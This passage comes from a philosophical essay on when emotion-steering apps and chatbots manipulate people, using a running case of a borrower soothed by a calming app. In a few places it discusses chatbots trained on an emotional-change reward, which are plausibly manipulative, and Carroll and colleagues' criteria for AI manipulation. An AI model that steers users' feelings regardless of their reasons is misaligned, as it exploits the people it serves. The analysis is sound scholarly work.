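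This view handles the cases that were difficult for the hidden-influence account. The father wants the trip cancelled and the advertisers want a sale, and neither chose a method to improve the other person's understanding. The view also covers fraudsters, who rarely care about deceiving people for its own sake and would use another method if it paid better. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether their claims are true.

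Klenk originally called manipulation "careless" influence but dropped the word because it misleadingly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*). Iago, for example, carefully plans to destroy Othello by stoking his jealousy, but does not care whether Othello sees good reasons for what he comes to believe.

So a transcript may not show whether a message is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The difference depends on why the speaker chose the sentence, which Klenk suggests investigating with a counterfactual. For example, reminders from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if the company would have sent them to keep people using the app even if they revealed no reason to meditate.

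The reward used to train a chatbot is good evidence of why it says what it says. Under EIBench's turn reward, a reply that helps the simulated user understand something earns credit only if it also improves that user's scores. On the indifference view, the chatbot that Zhu and colleagues trained is therefore plausibly manipulative even when its replies are kind and true.

### Good reasons used as levers

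Gorin argues that someone can manipulate a person by telling them the truth. The argument starts from a remark by the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills also defined manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin points out that these two claims can conflict, because someone who treats reasons as levers will use whichever reason works, and sometimes that is a good one.

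In one of Gorin's cases, a politician cares only about global warming but can't win an election on it. She has pollsters find out which policies voters want, argues for those policies persuasively, wins, and then pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin allows us to suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons and acted on them. In another case, a person plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving the intended victim sound advice and true information. The person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Anyone who later found the plan in the person's journal could reasonably complain of two months of manipulation, even though all the advice was good.

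Gorin later proposed, in a 2018 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". This is close to Klenk's view, except for the word "deliberately". Suppose a company lets software try a hundred messages on its users and keep the most calming one. The company never thought about reasons, so it hasn't deliberately avoided giving them. This indifference makes it manipulation under Klenk's definition, but arguably not under Gorin's.

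Suppose the software finds that an accurate explanation of the loan calms Mara best, and sends it. This isn't manipulation on Mills's definition, because the explanation contains no bad reasons, but it is on Klenk's, even though every sentence is true and Mara learns what she needs to know. Klenk's verdict sounds harsh but has some basis, because the same software would switch to guilt tomorrow if guilt worked better in tests, and would leave out the tripling rate if mentioning it made people anxious. Mara can fairly complain that she can't rely on the app, though she has little reason to complain about tonight's message.

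Klenk and Gorin both need to explain which reasons matter. Mara has a good reason to be calm tonight, because she needs to sleep, but also a good reason to stay worried until she has read the terms. A message could reveal the first reason while drawing her attention away from the second. Klenk leaves the question of what it takes to reveal reasons to someone for further research.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

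Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, and most people would hesitate to say that a music app has intentions. But even people may manipulate without quite meaning to. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only want their way and be reckless about how they get it, and needn't realise they have this aim. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts, seemingly to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that.

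Software raises the problem more sharply. Many websites automatically test several versions of a page and adopt the one that sells the most. The winning version may contain a trick that nobody at the company thought of. Philosophers have at least five answers to whether this is manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. Anyone who says this needs another way to rule out accidents, such as the intimidating effect of a very tall stranger.
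- Manipulation requires intention, so machines can't do it. Mara could then complain of manipulation if a person wrote the guilt message, but not if a program came up with the same words by trial and error.
- Machines manipulate only in a looser sense (Pepp and co-authors), or exert influence that is merely "manipulation-like" (Nyholm).
- Indifference is enough. Klenk reads the definition in terms of function, so it applies to a system with no mind at all. A "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and showing them reasons to watch is no part of that function.
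- A system manipulates if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively.

The choice between the third and fourth answers may not matter much in practice, because on either one something has happened to Mara that she can object to. Klenk supports this by looking at the victim's side. Whatever is wrong with Othello's jealousy would still be wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Klenk argues that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, and that the injustice can reach a person through technology.

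Defining manipulation by the designer's lack of care identifies a person to hold responsible, which the other answers don't do. But the definition is less plausible, because a system could learn a manipulative trick despite its designers' best efforts, and the effect on users would be the same. It is probably most sensible to use Klenk's test to decide whether a system manipulates, and the designers' care to decide how much to blame them.

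### Four questions for an AI system

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to make manipulation measurable. They describe four axes along which definitions of it vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check is to diagram how the system's actions affect its reward and see whether any path runs through a person's beliefs or feelings. A recommender system can get more clicks indirectly by changing people. A chatbot trained with EIBench's reward is rewarded for the emotional change itself, so it always has this incentive, whether the steering is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

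By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if the behaviour is part of a reasoning or planning process about how to achieve an objective, rather than a fluke. This doesn't require a conscious mind. They also mention a related test of whether the system would have adapted if its actions had affected the world differently. The chatbot trained on EIBench would plausibly pass, because training would have discouraged sympathy if it had angered the simulated users. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

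Covertness is hard to measure because the obvious method, asking people whether a system changed them, may itself prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that an influence someone is aware of is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The guilt message doesn't fit either category. Mara may see exactly what the app is doing, resent it and feel guilty anyway, which is neither persuasion in any ordinary sense nor coercion.

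To measure harm, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing Mara's mood with her mood an hour ago would treat every change as damage, including a welcome one, and her mood would have changed somewhat without the app. Even with a good estimate of how she would have felt, someone would still have to judge whether the difference was bad for her. Her calm is part of the harm if the loan is a trap and the music makes her less likely to read the terms.

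### Does every lullaby manipulate?

A lullaby doesn't give a baby a reason to sleep. The parent wants the baby to sleep and sings because singing works. That meets both of Klenk's conditions, so on the indifference view a lullaby is manipulation, and so is the slow music that Mara's app plays.

Klenk considers a general version of this objection, that the view counts far too much influence as manipulative, including much ordinary selling. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies that manipulation isn't necessarily wrong and suspects that it is often permissible, "as in cases where parents interact with younger children". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk still lists overly broad classification as a key challenge.

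The reply is consistent, but it creates two serious problems for Klenk. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* describes manipulation as morally dubious and urges designers to build systems that avoid it. If lullabies count as manipulation, a designer who followed this advice couldn't make a sleep-music app. The reply also undermines Klenk's argument that defining manipulation as hidden influence covers too many harmless cases, because Susser and colleagues could equally say that those cases are permissible manipulation.

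A better response would be to narrow the definition, since indifference to reasons seems objectionable mainly when someone has a decision to make and the feeling bears on it. A baby can't weigh reasons and has no decision to make, so the song doesn't stop it from considering anything. An adult who puts on slow music at bedtime already knows why she wants to sleep. On most nights, the app's music would be no worse for Mara than a lullaby. Tonight, though, her anxiety might lead her to go back to the contract and check the interest rate, and the music could remove that anxiety without giving her any information about the loan.

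## The view that steering is manipulation when it makes feelings unfitting or wears down the will

If a lullaby and the music on Mara's app differ morally, the difference seems to lie in which feeling each one takes away. Noggle's definition of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) can take this difference into account, because it depends on whether the influencer is trying to make someone's state of mind better or worse.

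### Ideals for feelings

Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological "levers" with ideal settings. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, and the person attends to the relevant ones. Their desires match their own view of what they have most reason to do. Their emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings, or further away than they already were.

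In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be a little sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her, though anger doesn't fit the situation. In another, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. Her partner Jack reminds her of them while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. Jill's fear may fit her situation at work, but Jack manipulates her by making it dominate a decision it has nothing to do with.

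Suppose the lender knows that Mara's rate will triple and has the app play slow music so that she stops worrying. This is manipulation, because the lender is trying to remove a fear that it knows is warranted. If the loan is ordinary and Mara is frightened only because she has mistaken the yearly payment for the monthly one, the same music moves her toward the ideal, and playing it isn't manipulation. Noggle calls this second kind of influence "non-rational counselling". A psychologist does something similar when using conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment. Noggle concludes that no technique is manipulative in itself.

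If Kurth is right about anxiety, Mara's anxiety can be fitting until she has read the loan's terms, even if the loan is sound. In that case, someone who knows the loan is sound could still do wrong by switching off her anxiety.

### Unfitting, unhelpful and immoral

Noggle calls an emotion that meets the ideal "appropriate", which is ambiguous. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who wrote *Rational Sentimentalism*, warn against the moralistic fallacy of concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Mara may envy a friend who bought a house without borrowing. If the friend's luck really is enviable, her envy fits, even if it is unkind and makes her miserable. An app that removed it would make her nicer and happier, but her feelings would reflect her friend's luck less accurately.

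Whether that would be manipulation depends on what "appropriate" means. Noggle doesn't always distinguish its meanings. One example of harmless influence in *Manipulative Actions* involves making someone sad enough to give starving children the "morally proper" weight.

In Mara's case, it seems best to read "appropriate" as "fitting". Otherwise the lender could defend the music by pointing out that she slept better. But this reading also counts some kind and useful acts as manipulation, so anyone who adopts it should also accept that manipulation is sometimes justified.

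### Whose standard counts?

People often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for, so a definition like this one has to specify whose opinion matters. Noggle chooses the influencer's, mainly arguing that just as a liar says what they believe to be false, a manipulator tries to produce a state that they consider faulty. Noggle adds that people could otherwise manipulate without knowing it, and that it makes little sense to forbid an act if people can't tell when they are doing it.

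One odd result of Noggle's view is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says we should condemn him for his racism instead. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, think manipulation depends on whether the resulting mental state is actually faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

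The dispute matters for machines. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle says that to decide whether this was manipulative, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, how Smith expects to change that, and how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be. A closed loop's estimate is something like the first of these and its choice of action is something like the second, but it has nothing like a view of how angry Jones ought to be.

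A target expressed as valence and arousal contains no information about whether a feeling is fitting, so the target state doesn't fill that gap. Two versions of Mara's evening could be identical except that the loan is a trap in one and harmless in the other. In both, the app puts her at valence 3 and arousal 7, and its final target is (6, 3). With a step size of 0.5, MindMelody's rule gives (4.5, 5) as the next target both times. This moves her away from a fitting fear if the loan is a trap, but relieves a groundless one if the loan is harmless. No calculation that uses only these numbers could distinguish the two evenings, because the numbers are the same.

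More detailed emotional measurements would help only a little. Noggle points out that sadness, anger, annoyance and shame are all negative but are appropriate under different conditions, so a system that could distinguish them could narrow down which conditions to check. It would still have to check them, and a sensor on Mara's wrist can't detect the relevant fact about her fear, which is in the contract.

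By the influencer's standard, a system with no view about which feelings fit can't manipulate Mara, because it has no standard to violate. Treating the target state as the system's opinion of how she should feel would make things worse, since every push toward the target would then count as sincere, whatever the target was. A lender who knows about the tripling rate still manipulates her through the software. But if nobody at the company ever considered whether users' fears were justified, nobody has manipulated her in Noggle's 1996 sense, although the indifference view condemns this kind of carelessness.

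By an objective standard, the app manipulates Mara whenever it calms a fear that the loan merits, and anyone can check this by reading the contract. But that standard would also count a friend as a manipulator if he calmed her after honestly misreading the contract, which seems unfair. I would keep Noggle's standard, the influencer's own, for people, where the parallel with lying is convincing, and use the objective one for systems that have no opinions. A chatbot that has read the contract is somewhere in between. If it has registered that the rate triples and soothes her anyway, Noggle's standard may begin to apply too.

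### Does manipulation have to be bad for the person?

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of Noggle's account and supports it with pairs of similar cases. In Barnhill's version of the guilt-tripping father case, the father's real objection to the trip is the expense, so he makes his daughter feel guilt that he thinks is excessive. In the companion case, the daughter has embezzled money, and the father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and she should return it. She feels just as guilty, but the guilt is deserved, so Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation.

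But Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is too broad. In one invented case, an adviser tells a president that an invasion would help him get re-elected. The adviser knows that if the president goes to war for that reason, he is far more selfish than he ought to be. Yet the adviser seems only to have given him information and advice. Barnhill therefore adds that manipulation must make people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances.

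The word "typically" allows for manipulation that happens to benefit someone. Barnhill calls it manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. If the music leads Mara to sign a risky loan that luckily saves her from eviction, the app has still manipulated her, because losing a fitting fear is usually bad for people. But an app that made her greedier than she should be, so that she haggled for a lower rate, would not count as manipulating her.

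Barnhill also excludes drugging from manipulation. If the father secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable, he does something terrible to her, but Barnhill thinks manipulation has to work more directly on a person's psychology. Barnhill admits that "directly" needs a more precise definition. Slow music is presumably direct enough, since Barnhill counts baking cookies to make a house smell inviting to buyers as manipulation. Electrical stimulation of the brain looks more like the drug. If so, a system that used it to steer people's emotions might not be manipulating them, but it would be doing something worse.

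### Pressure that leaves the feeling alone

Some tactics seem manipulative without making any feeling unfitting. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. Her alarm would be reasonable. Or suppose Mara's app asks her every ten minutes whether she has signed yet, and at midnight she signs to make it stop, though she is as afraid of the loan as before.

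The pressure account fits these cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986). They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward, though far from impossible. Joel Feinberg similarly ranked ways of getting people to act by how forceful they are, from compulsion to simple requests, and placed manipulation as milder than coercion.

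Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer's main aim shifts from convincing someone in good faith to getting their agreement through calculated pressure on "manipulable features" of their motivation.

On this account, Mara's midnight signature is a clear case of manipulation, and a companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave might be another. The slow music doesn't count as manipulation, because it puts no pressure on her. That doesn't count heavily against the account, since most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. We could say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but then it would be puzzling that people use one word for two such different things.

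### Is giving in a mistake?

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to solve this puzzle with his Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unfitting fear. Pressure produces weakness of will (akrasia), which is acting against one's own judgment about what is best. At midnight Mara still thinks she should wait until morning, but she signs anyway, so her mistake is in her choice rather than in her feelings or beliefs.

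The 1996 paper already counted temptation as manipulation because it makes a person's strongest desire diverge from their judgment. The newer account extends this idea to nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works through weakness of will, and the older examples partly support him. The patient who takes the drug may have reasonably decided that good relations with the doctor matter more than avoiding a pill. Mark's wife may judge that a bad lunch is better than the risk that he will hurt himself. If so, neither acts against their own judgment, because the pressure has changed which option is best. Noggle could deny that these are cases of manipulation, but emotional blackmail is one of the standard examples that a theory of manipulation is supposed to explain. The Mistake Account therefore seems right about pressure that wears a person down, but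 doubtful about pressure that makes the consequences of refusing worse. To know which kind Mara faced, we would have to ask what she thought best when she signed, because we couldn't learn that from her pulse.

Cohen also questions whether mistakes are bad in a way that explains what is wrong with manipulation. People make mistakes on their own every day, but someone who discovers that a manipulator caused their mistake usually feels violated.

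Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition does better here because it centres on exploitation. He defines manipulation as intentionally exploiting a person's capacity to deliberate and act, so that they respond badly to their reasons. The person may fail to do what they have reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. If the loan is good but Mara signs out of guilt, she has made a sensible choice for a bad reason, and she can complain that the app exploited her conscience. Renzo applies the definition to well-meant manipulation too.

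It is less clear which reasons count. The tripling rate gives Mara a reason to refuse even if she hasn't read that far, but she can hardly respond to a reason she doesn't know about. Renzo also requires intention, which again raises the problem of software that has none.

### Grief, anger, stage fright and moods

Renzo's definition concerns reasons for action, so it barely applies to feelings that don't lead to action. Suppose an app lifts a man's grief a week after his mother's death, and he makes no decisions that week. Under Noggle's definition, this is manipulation if whoever set the app's target thinks he ought to be grieving. It may not be manipulation under Barnhill's, because relief from pain is usually in a person's interest. Most people would see little wrong with trying to cheer him up, and the philosopher Patricia Greenspan cites cheering up a friend as an example of manipulation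 that we often endorse.

Grief is also a problem for any theory of fitting emotions. If grief is fitting because of the loss, it is hard to see why it should ever fade, since the loss is just as real ten years later. Noggle's point about attention helps a little. The man's mother is still dead when his daughter has a birthday party, but his mother's death isn't the most important thing about the party, so an app that eased his grief for the afternoon wouldn't lead him astray. It would be much harder to defend an app that removed his grief before he had decided whether to go to the funeral.

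Anger at work is a simpler case. A warehouse might withhold overtime pay and give its staff a wellness app that calms them whenever they get angry. Their anger is fitting, and it might get them paid. If the managers know this, the app is manipulation by Noggle's and Barnhill's standards, and probably by Renzo's. The managers may reply that angry workers shout at their colleagues. That could justify teaching people to complain without shouting, but it doesn't show that the anger is misplaced.

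The theory works less well when someone provokes fitting anger in order to exploit it. Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks so that opponents will respond angrily and put off undecided voters. The opponents' anger is reasonable, but the politician has still manipulated them. A steering system could do the same to the warehouse staff by showing them true reports of injustice elsewhere whenever a union vote was due. Noggle might say that the reports distract them from the vote, but that reply doesn't work against Klenk's example, because opponents are right to be angry about the politician's remarks.

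Stage fright can change the danger it responds to. A well-prepared violinist who is terrified of humiliation may be overestimating the danger, in which case calming her is harmless. But if her hands shake when she is afraid, her fear makes a bad performance likely and is therefore partly justified. An app that relaxes her removes some of the danger along with the fear, so it doesn't give her a false sense of security. Mara's case is different because her interest rate will triple however relaxed she is.

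Moods are a harder case because they may not be about anything. If they aren't, an app that lifted Mara's gloom wouldn't violate the ideal that emotions should suit their objects. But moods still affect what people notice and believe, which Noggle's other ideals cover. A cheerful Mara may skim past the clause about the second year, or wrongly take her good mood as a sign that the loan is fine. So someone who cheers her up to get her signature can be manipulating her even if cheerfulness itself is never a mistake.

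## The view that a good result can justify steering, and the comparison with therapy

It is easy to criticise the motive of someone who cheers Mara up to get her signature. Suppose instead that the loan is sound, she has read the terms twice, and her app's designers only want her to sleep. The app plays slow music, her pulse falls, and she sleeps. Anyone who still objects has to explain what is wrong with making an anxious person feel better. Some philosophers think nothing is wrong with it, even if it counts as manipulation.

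### Manipulation as a neutral tool

In *Modulated feelings*, Fischer and Illies (2018) define manipulation without assuming that it is bad. They start from Aristotle's idea that people pursue an end because they consider it good, useful or pleasurable. Each of these gives others a way to influence them. The lender could argue that the loan is good for Mara, make it more useful to her by cutting the rate, or make signing feel like a relief. Only the last is manipulation, which on this account works by changing how pleasant or unpleasant an option feels. If Mara could not refuse, the influence would be force or coercion instead.

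Fischer and Illies distinguish manipulation from the lies that often accompany it. In 1990, before the first Gulf War, a sobbing young woman called Nayirah told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken the incubators from a Kuwaiti hospital and left the babies to die. The story was made up. Nayirah was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, and a public relations firm had staged the event. For Fischer and Illies, the manipulation lay in the performance, which worked on viewers' compassion and would have been manipulative even if the story had been true.

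The same technique can serve a good end. A school canteen can display fast food temptingly to make money, or display healthy food just as temptingly so that pupils eat better. People also use such techniques on themselves, such as picturing something pleasant to relieve stress. They expect this to work even though they know what they are doing.

Slow music fits the definition a little awkwardly. A manipulator has to make someone "do, desire, or believe" something, and an app meant only to calm Mara doesn't seem meant to do any of these. But Fischer and Illies count stress relief through mental images as self-manipulation, so they would presumably count the music as manipulation too.

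A neutral definition of manipulation doesn't tell us which cases are wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who adopts one still has to explain why those cases are wrong. If they are wrong only because they have bad results, then the guilt message is as acceptable as the music whenever both leave Mara equally calm and well off, which few people would accept.

### Is manipulation usually bad?

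Cohen (2025) goes further in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, claiming that manipulation is "not even typically bad". On this view, it seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree. The better the description "operating a person like a mechanism" fits an influence, the more manipulative it is. The description fits better when the influencer gets into the person's head, exploits a vulnerability, hides what is going on, causes effects the person doesn't want, or does something unusual for the situation. No single feature is necessary.

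Slow music from an app Mara installed to calm her down has few of these features, while the guilt message has most of them. The closed loop is an odd case because the metaphor fits it almost literally. Cohen could agree that it fits and still deny that this makes the music bad.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen gives two arguments. The first is that no single feature that would make influence wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. Every case could still have at least one such feature, so Cohen needs a case with none. A host who sees that a guest is nervous and turns the conversation to the guest's favourite subject seems to be one.

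Cohen's second argument is that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. Cohen argues that a good human life depends on it so heavily that we can't plausibly call it bad even to a degree. The philosopher Sarah Buss made a related argument in 2005. She pointed out that courtship often involves manipulation and denied that an autonomous person would reject all such influence.

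These arguments are convincing for hosts and lovers, but less so for apps. A guest can notice what the host is doing, laugh about it, and do the same for the host next week. Mara can't do any of that with her app. Her worry about the loan also concerns money she may not be able to repay, which isn't social friction. Cohen gives good reasons to doubt that manipulation is always wrong, but each kind of steering still needs its own justification.

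### Nudges and unavoidable influence

Defenders of nudges offer one. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the fruit.

The example of Jones, who bumps a rival out of the subway car, shows that this argument isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't refute every version of the defence. Jones replaces a harmless jostle with one that makes the rival miss an interview, while the manager replaces one arrangement of food with another that is better for the customers. A defender can say that a deliberate influence is acceptable when it only replaces an accidental one that was no more respectful. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argued in 2022 that this "mere substitution" defence works for interventions in the brain as well as for nudges.

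Even so, the defence covers little of what a closed loop does. Mara's app has to have some background colour, so choosing a soothing blue just replaces one influence with another. But the app doesn't have to read her pulse, have a target for her feelings and keep correcting her until she reaches it, and most apps do none of this.

Other defenders of nudging accept that some nudges are manipulative but argue that the benefits can still justify them. This seems a better approach for emotional steering too, because those who take it admit that the designers had a choice.

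### Helping people reach their own goals

If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, then manipulation that helped them would not be wrong at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most people find this implausible and that few if any philosophers defend it.

Massimo Renzo's explanation draws on Kant's principle that we shouldn't treat people merely as means. Renzo considers someone who manipulates another person into reaching a goal the person already has. The manipulator cares about the person's happiness but doesn't leave them free to decide whether and how to pursue the goal. Renzo writes, "I am still imposing my end on you."

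Suppose Mara wants to clear her credit card debt, and the loan would let her do so at half the interest. The app makes her feel guilty until she signs. She reaches her goal, but she might have preferred to borrow from her sister or put the goal off for a year, and the app took those choices away from her. The objection is weaker for slow music that she requested by tapping "help me relax". If that request counts as valid consent, the music is part of her own way of pursuing her goal.

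Another objection to steering appeals to results. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders, who probably lack critical information. Mara's app may measure her pulse accurately but have no information about her job ending in June. Someone who thinks good results justify steering can't dismiss this objection, because it also judges steering by its results.

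But it does depend on who knows more. Barnhill's nurse, who flirts with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine, probably understands the medicine better than he does. Critics of manipulation can also be badly informed outsiders. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A critic who thinks loans like Mara's are foolish could be too quick to conclude that an app manipulated her into taking one.

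### Pleasure that a person doesn't want

In the French film *Amélie*, a shy young woman secretly tries to make other people happy. She sets up a love affair, and she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* argues that the people she manipulated could fairly complain, and that she may not have benefited them at all.

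The argument depends on what makes something good for a person. The paper defends a "veto power view", on which love, knowledge and pleasure are potential goods that become good for a person only if that person is willing to have them. On some other theories, pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. Being willing is different from having an appetite, since someone may salivate over a bowl of walnuts but be unwilling to eat them because they are for guests.

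In the paper's example, a single person doesn't want a love affair at the moment, perhaps because they have a big project to finish. On the veto power view, an affair wouldn't be good for them now even if it were pure bliss, so a matchmaker who arranged one would have no benefit to weigh against the interference. People can also veto a method. Someone who is looking for love may still not want friends to rig the seating at a dinner party.

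Mara might decide to stay worried until she has finished reading the contract, because worry keeps her careful. If the app calms her anyway, the calm is pleasant but, on this view, doesn't benefit her. There would then be no benefit to weigh against her autonomy, so the appeal to a good result would fail.

The view still permits friends to throw a surprise party if they have good grounds to presume that the person would welcome it, and an app with detailed information about a user might sometimes meet the same condition. The paper also allows that overriding a person's present wishes may be a justifiable last resort when their interests have "shriveled to a nub", as in depression.

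Still, the veto power view seems too strong. If someone refuses a painkiller out of misplaced guilt and a nurse secretly gives it to them, they are in less pain, and it would be strange to say that nothing good has happened to them. It is simpler to accept that unwanted pleasure can benefit someone and that imposing it can still wrong them. The paper raises a doubt about whether this explains why that person in particular has a complaint, if their wishes make no difference to their interests. But a neighbour who repaints your front door without asking wrongs you even if the door looks better.

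### How therapy differs

Defenders of emotional steering can point to therapy, because therapists change people's feelings on purpose and patients often thank them for it. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This could explain why it matters whether a therapist or a lender offers Mara a breathing exercise.

In therapy, the patient and therapist normally agree on the goal, which need not be to reduce distress. A man who dreads dealing with money might want to open his bills on the day they arrive, whether or not he feels anxious. Some chatbots also start with the user's own goal. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested one that first identifies the user's problem and expectations, then helps the user find a small step forward.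 Mara, by contrast, may not know who chose calm as her goal.

A patient also knows that the therapist is trying to change how they feel, and can ask what an exercise is for. Mara could ask her app why it played a particular song only if its designers had built in a way to ask.

Therapists have a duty to act for the patient's benefit. A therapist who earned a commission on a patient's loan would have a conflict of interest, and a lender that offers a calming app has the same conflict from the start. An independent developer may have no such conflict and may wish users well, but this protects users less than a duty would, since the developer could later sell the app to a lender.

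If a therapist does wrong, the patient can usually complain to a professional body or sue. People can be accountable for software too. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researchers who developed the chatbot Therabot checked its conversations against good therapeutic practice and were ready to step in if a patient was in danger. But Kuta and colleagues cite a count of at least 41 mental health chatbots on the market by 2019, many of which no professional had reviewed.

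Therapists often aim to make their help unnecessary. A therapist might teach Mara to notice a frightening thought about money and check it against the contract, hoping she will eventually do this alone. An app that plays music whenever her pulse rises could calm her every night for ten years and leave her no better at facing a bill. Some patients need treatment for life, and that doesn't make their treatment manipulative. Whether treatment is meant to restore the patient's own ability to regulate emotion, where possible, matters more than whether it ends.

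This describes ideal therapy, and actual care often falls short. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *From Regulation to Support*, warn that emotion-tracking systems can give professionals and institutions more power to decide which emotions are "problematic". They also point to the long history of treating women's emotions as "hysteria". So calling something therapy doesn't make it respectful, and an app could meet most of the terms above without being therapy.

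### How open does therapy have to be?

The contrast is weakest on disclosure. Psychotherapists disagree about how much of the benefit comes from specific techniques and how much from the patient's expectation of getting better and their relationship with the therapist. They also disagree about whether they must tell patients this.

A patient who chooses a therapy for its special technique may be mistaken about what they are agreeing to, which is a reason to tell them that the treatment works partly because they expect it to. But telling them might weaken the expectation that was helping them. Most patients come to get better and may not much care what makes the treatment work.

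If therapists keep quiet to protect the benefit, they rely on an influence that may work partly because the patient doesn't understand it. The patient knows who is influencing them and why, but not fully how, so the therapy doesn't meet Susser and colleagues' standard for openness. Mara similarly doesn't understand how the music affects her, so in this respect therapy and steering differ only by degree.

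Kuta and colleagues' trial shows why the question is hard to settle. They assigned 147 adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment to the therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or no intervention for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered scores on one depression questionnaire compared with no intervention, by similar amounts (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations), and they did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. We would expect this if the shared ingredients produced most of the benefit. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot, and only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of those using ChatGPT.

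A therapist could probably be honest simply by saying that hope and a good working relationship are part of how the treatment helps. It is unclear how much this would reduce the treatment's benefit. Even a patient who is never told this has an agreed goal, a therapist with a duty to them, and somewhere to complain. If the lender had secretly chosen Mara's target, she would lack much more than an explanation of the music.

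### What the therapy chatbot trials found

The best-known trial is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, in which Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot. They recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted users daily for four weeks. For another four weeks, users could still start conversations but received no prompts.

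Dartmouth reported that after eight weeks, average symptoms had fallen by 51% in Therabot users with depression and by 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders. These figures are changes from the users' own starting scores. People on waiting lists often improve too, so the chatbot may have caused only part of the change.

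Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so the comparison relies on other studies. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and reported as much trust and collaboration as patients typically report with human therapists. Heinz still said no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial is good evidence for a supervised chatbot but weaker evidence for an unsupervised one.

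A larger trial appeared in July 2026. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waiting list for 12 weeks. The table gives their average anxiety scores on a scale from 0 to 21:

| | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
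| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

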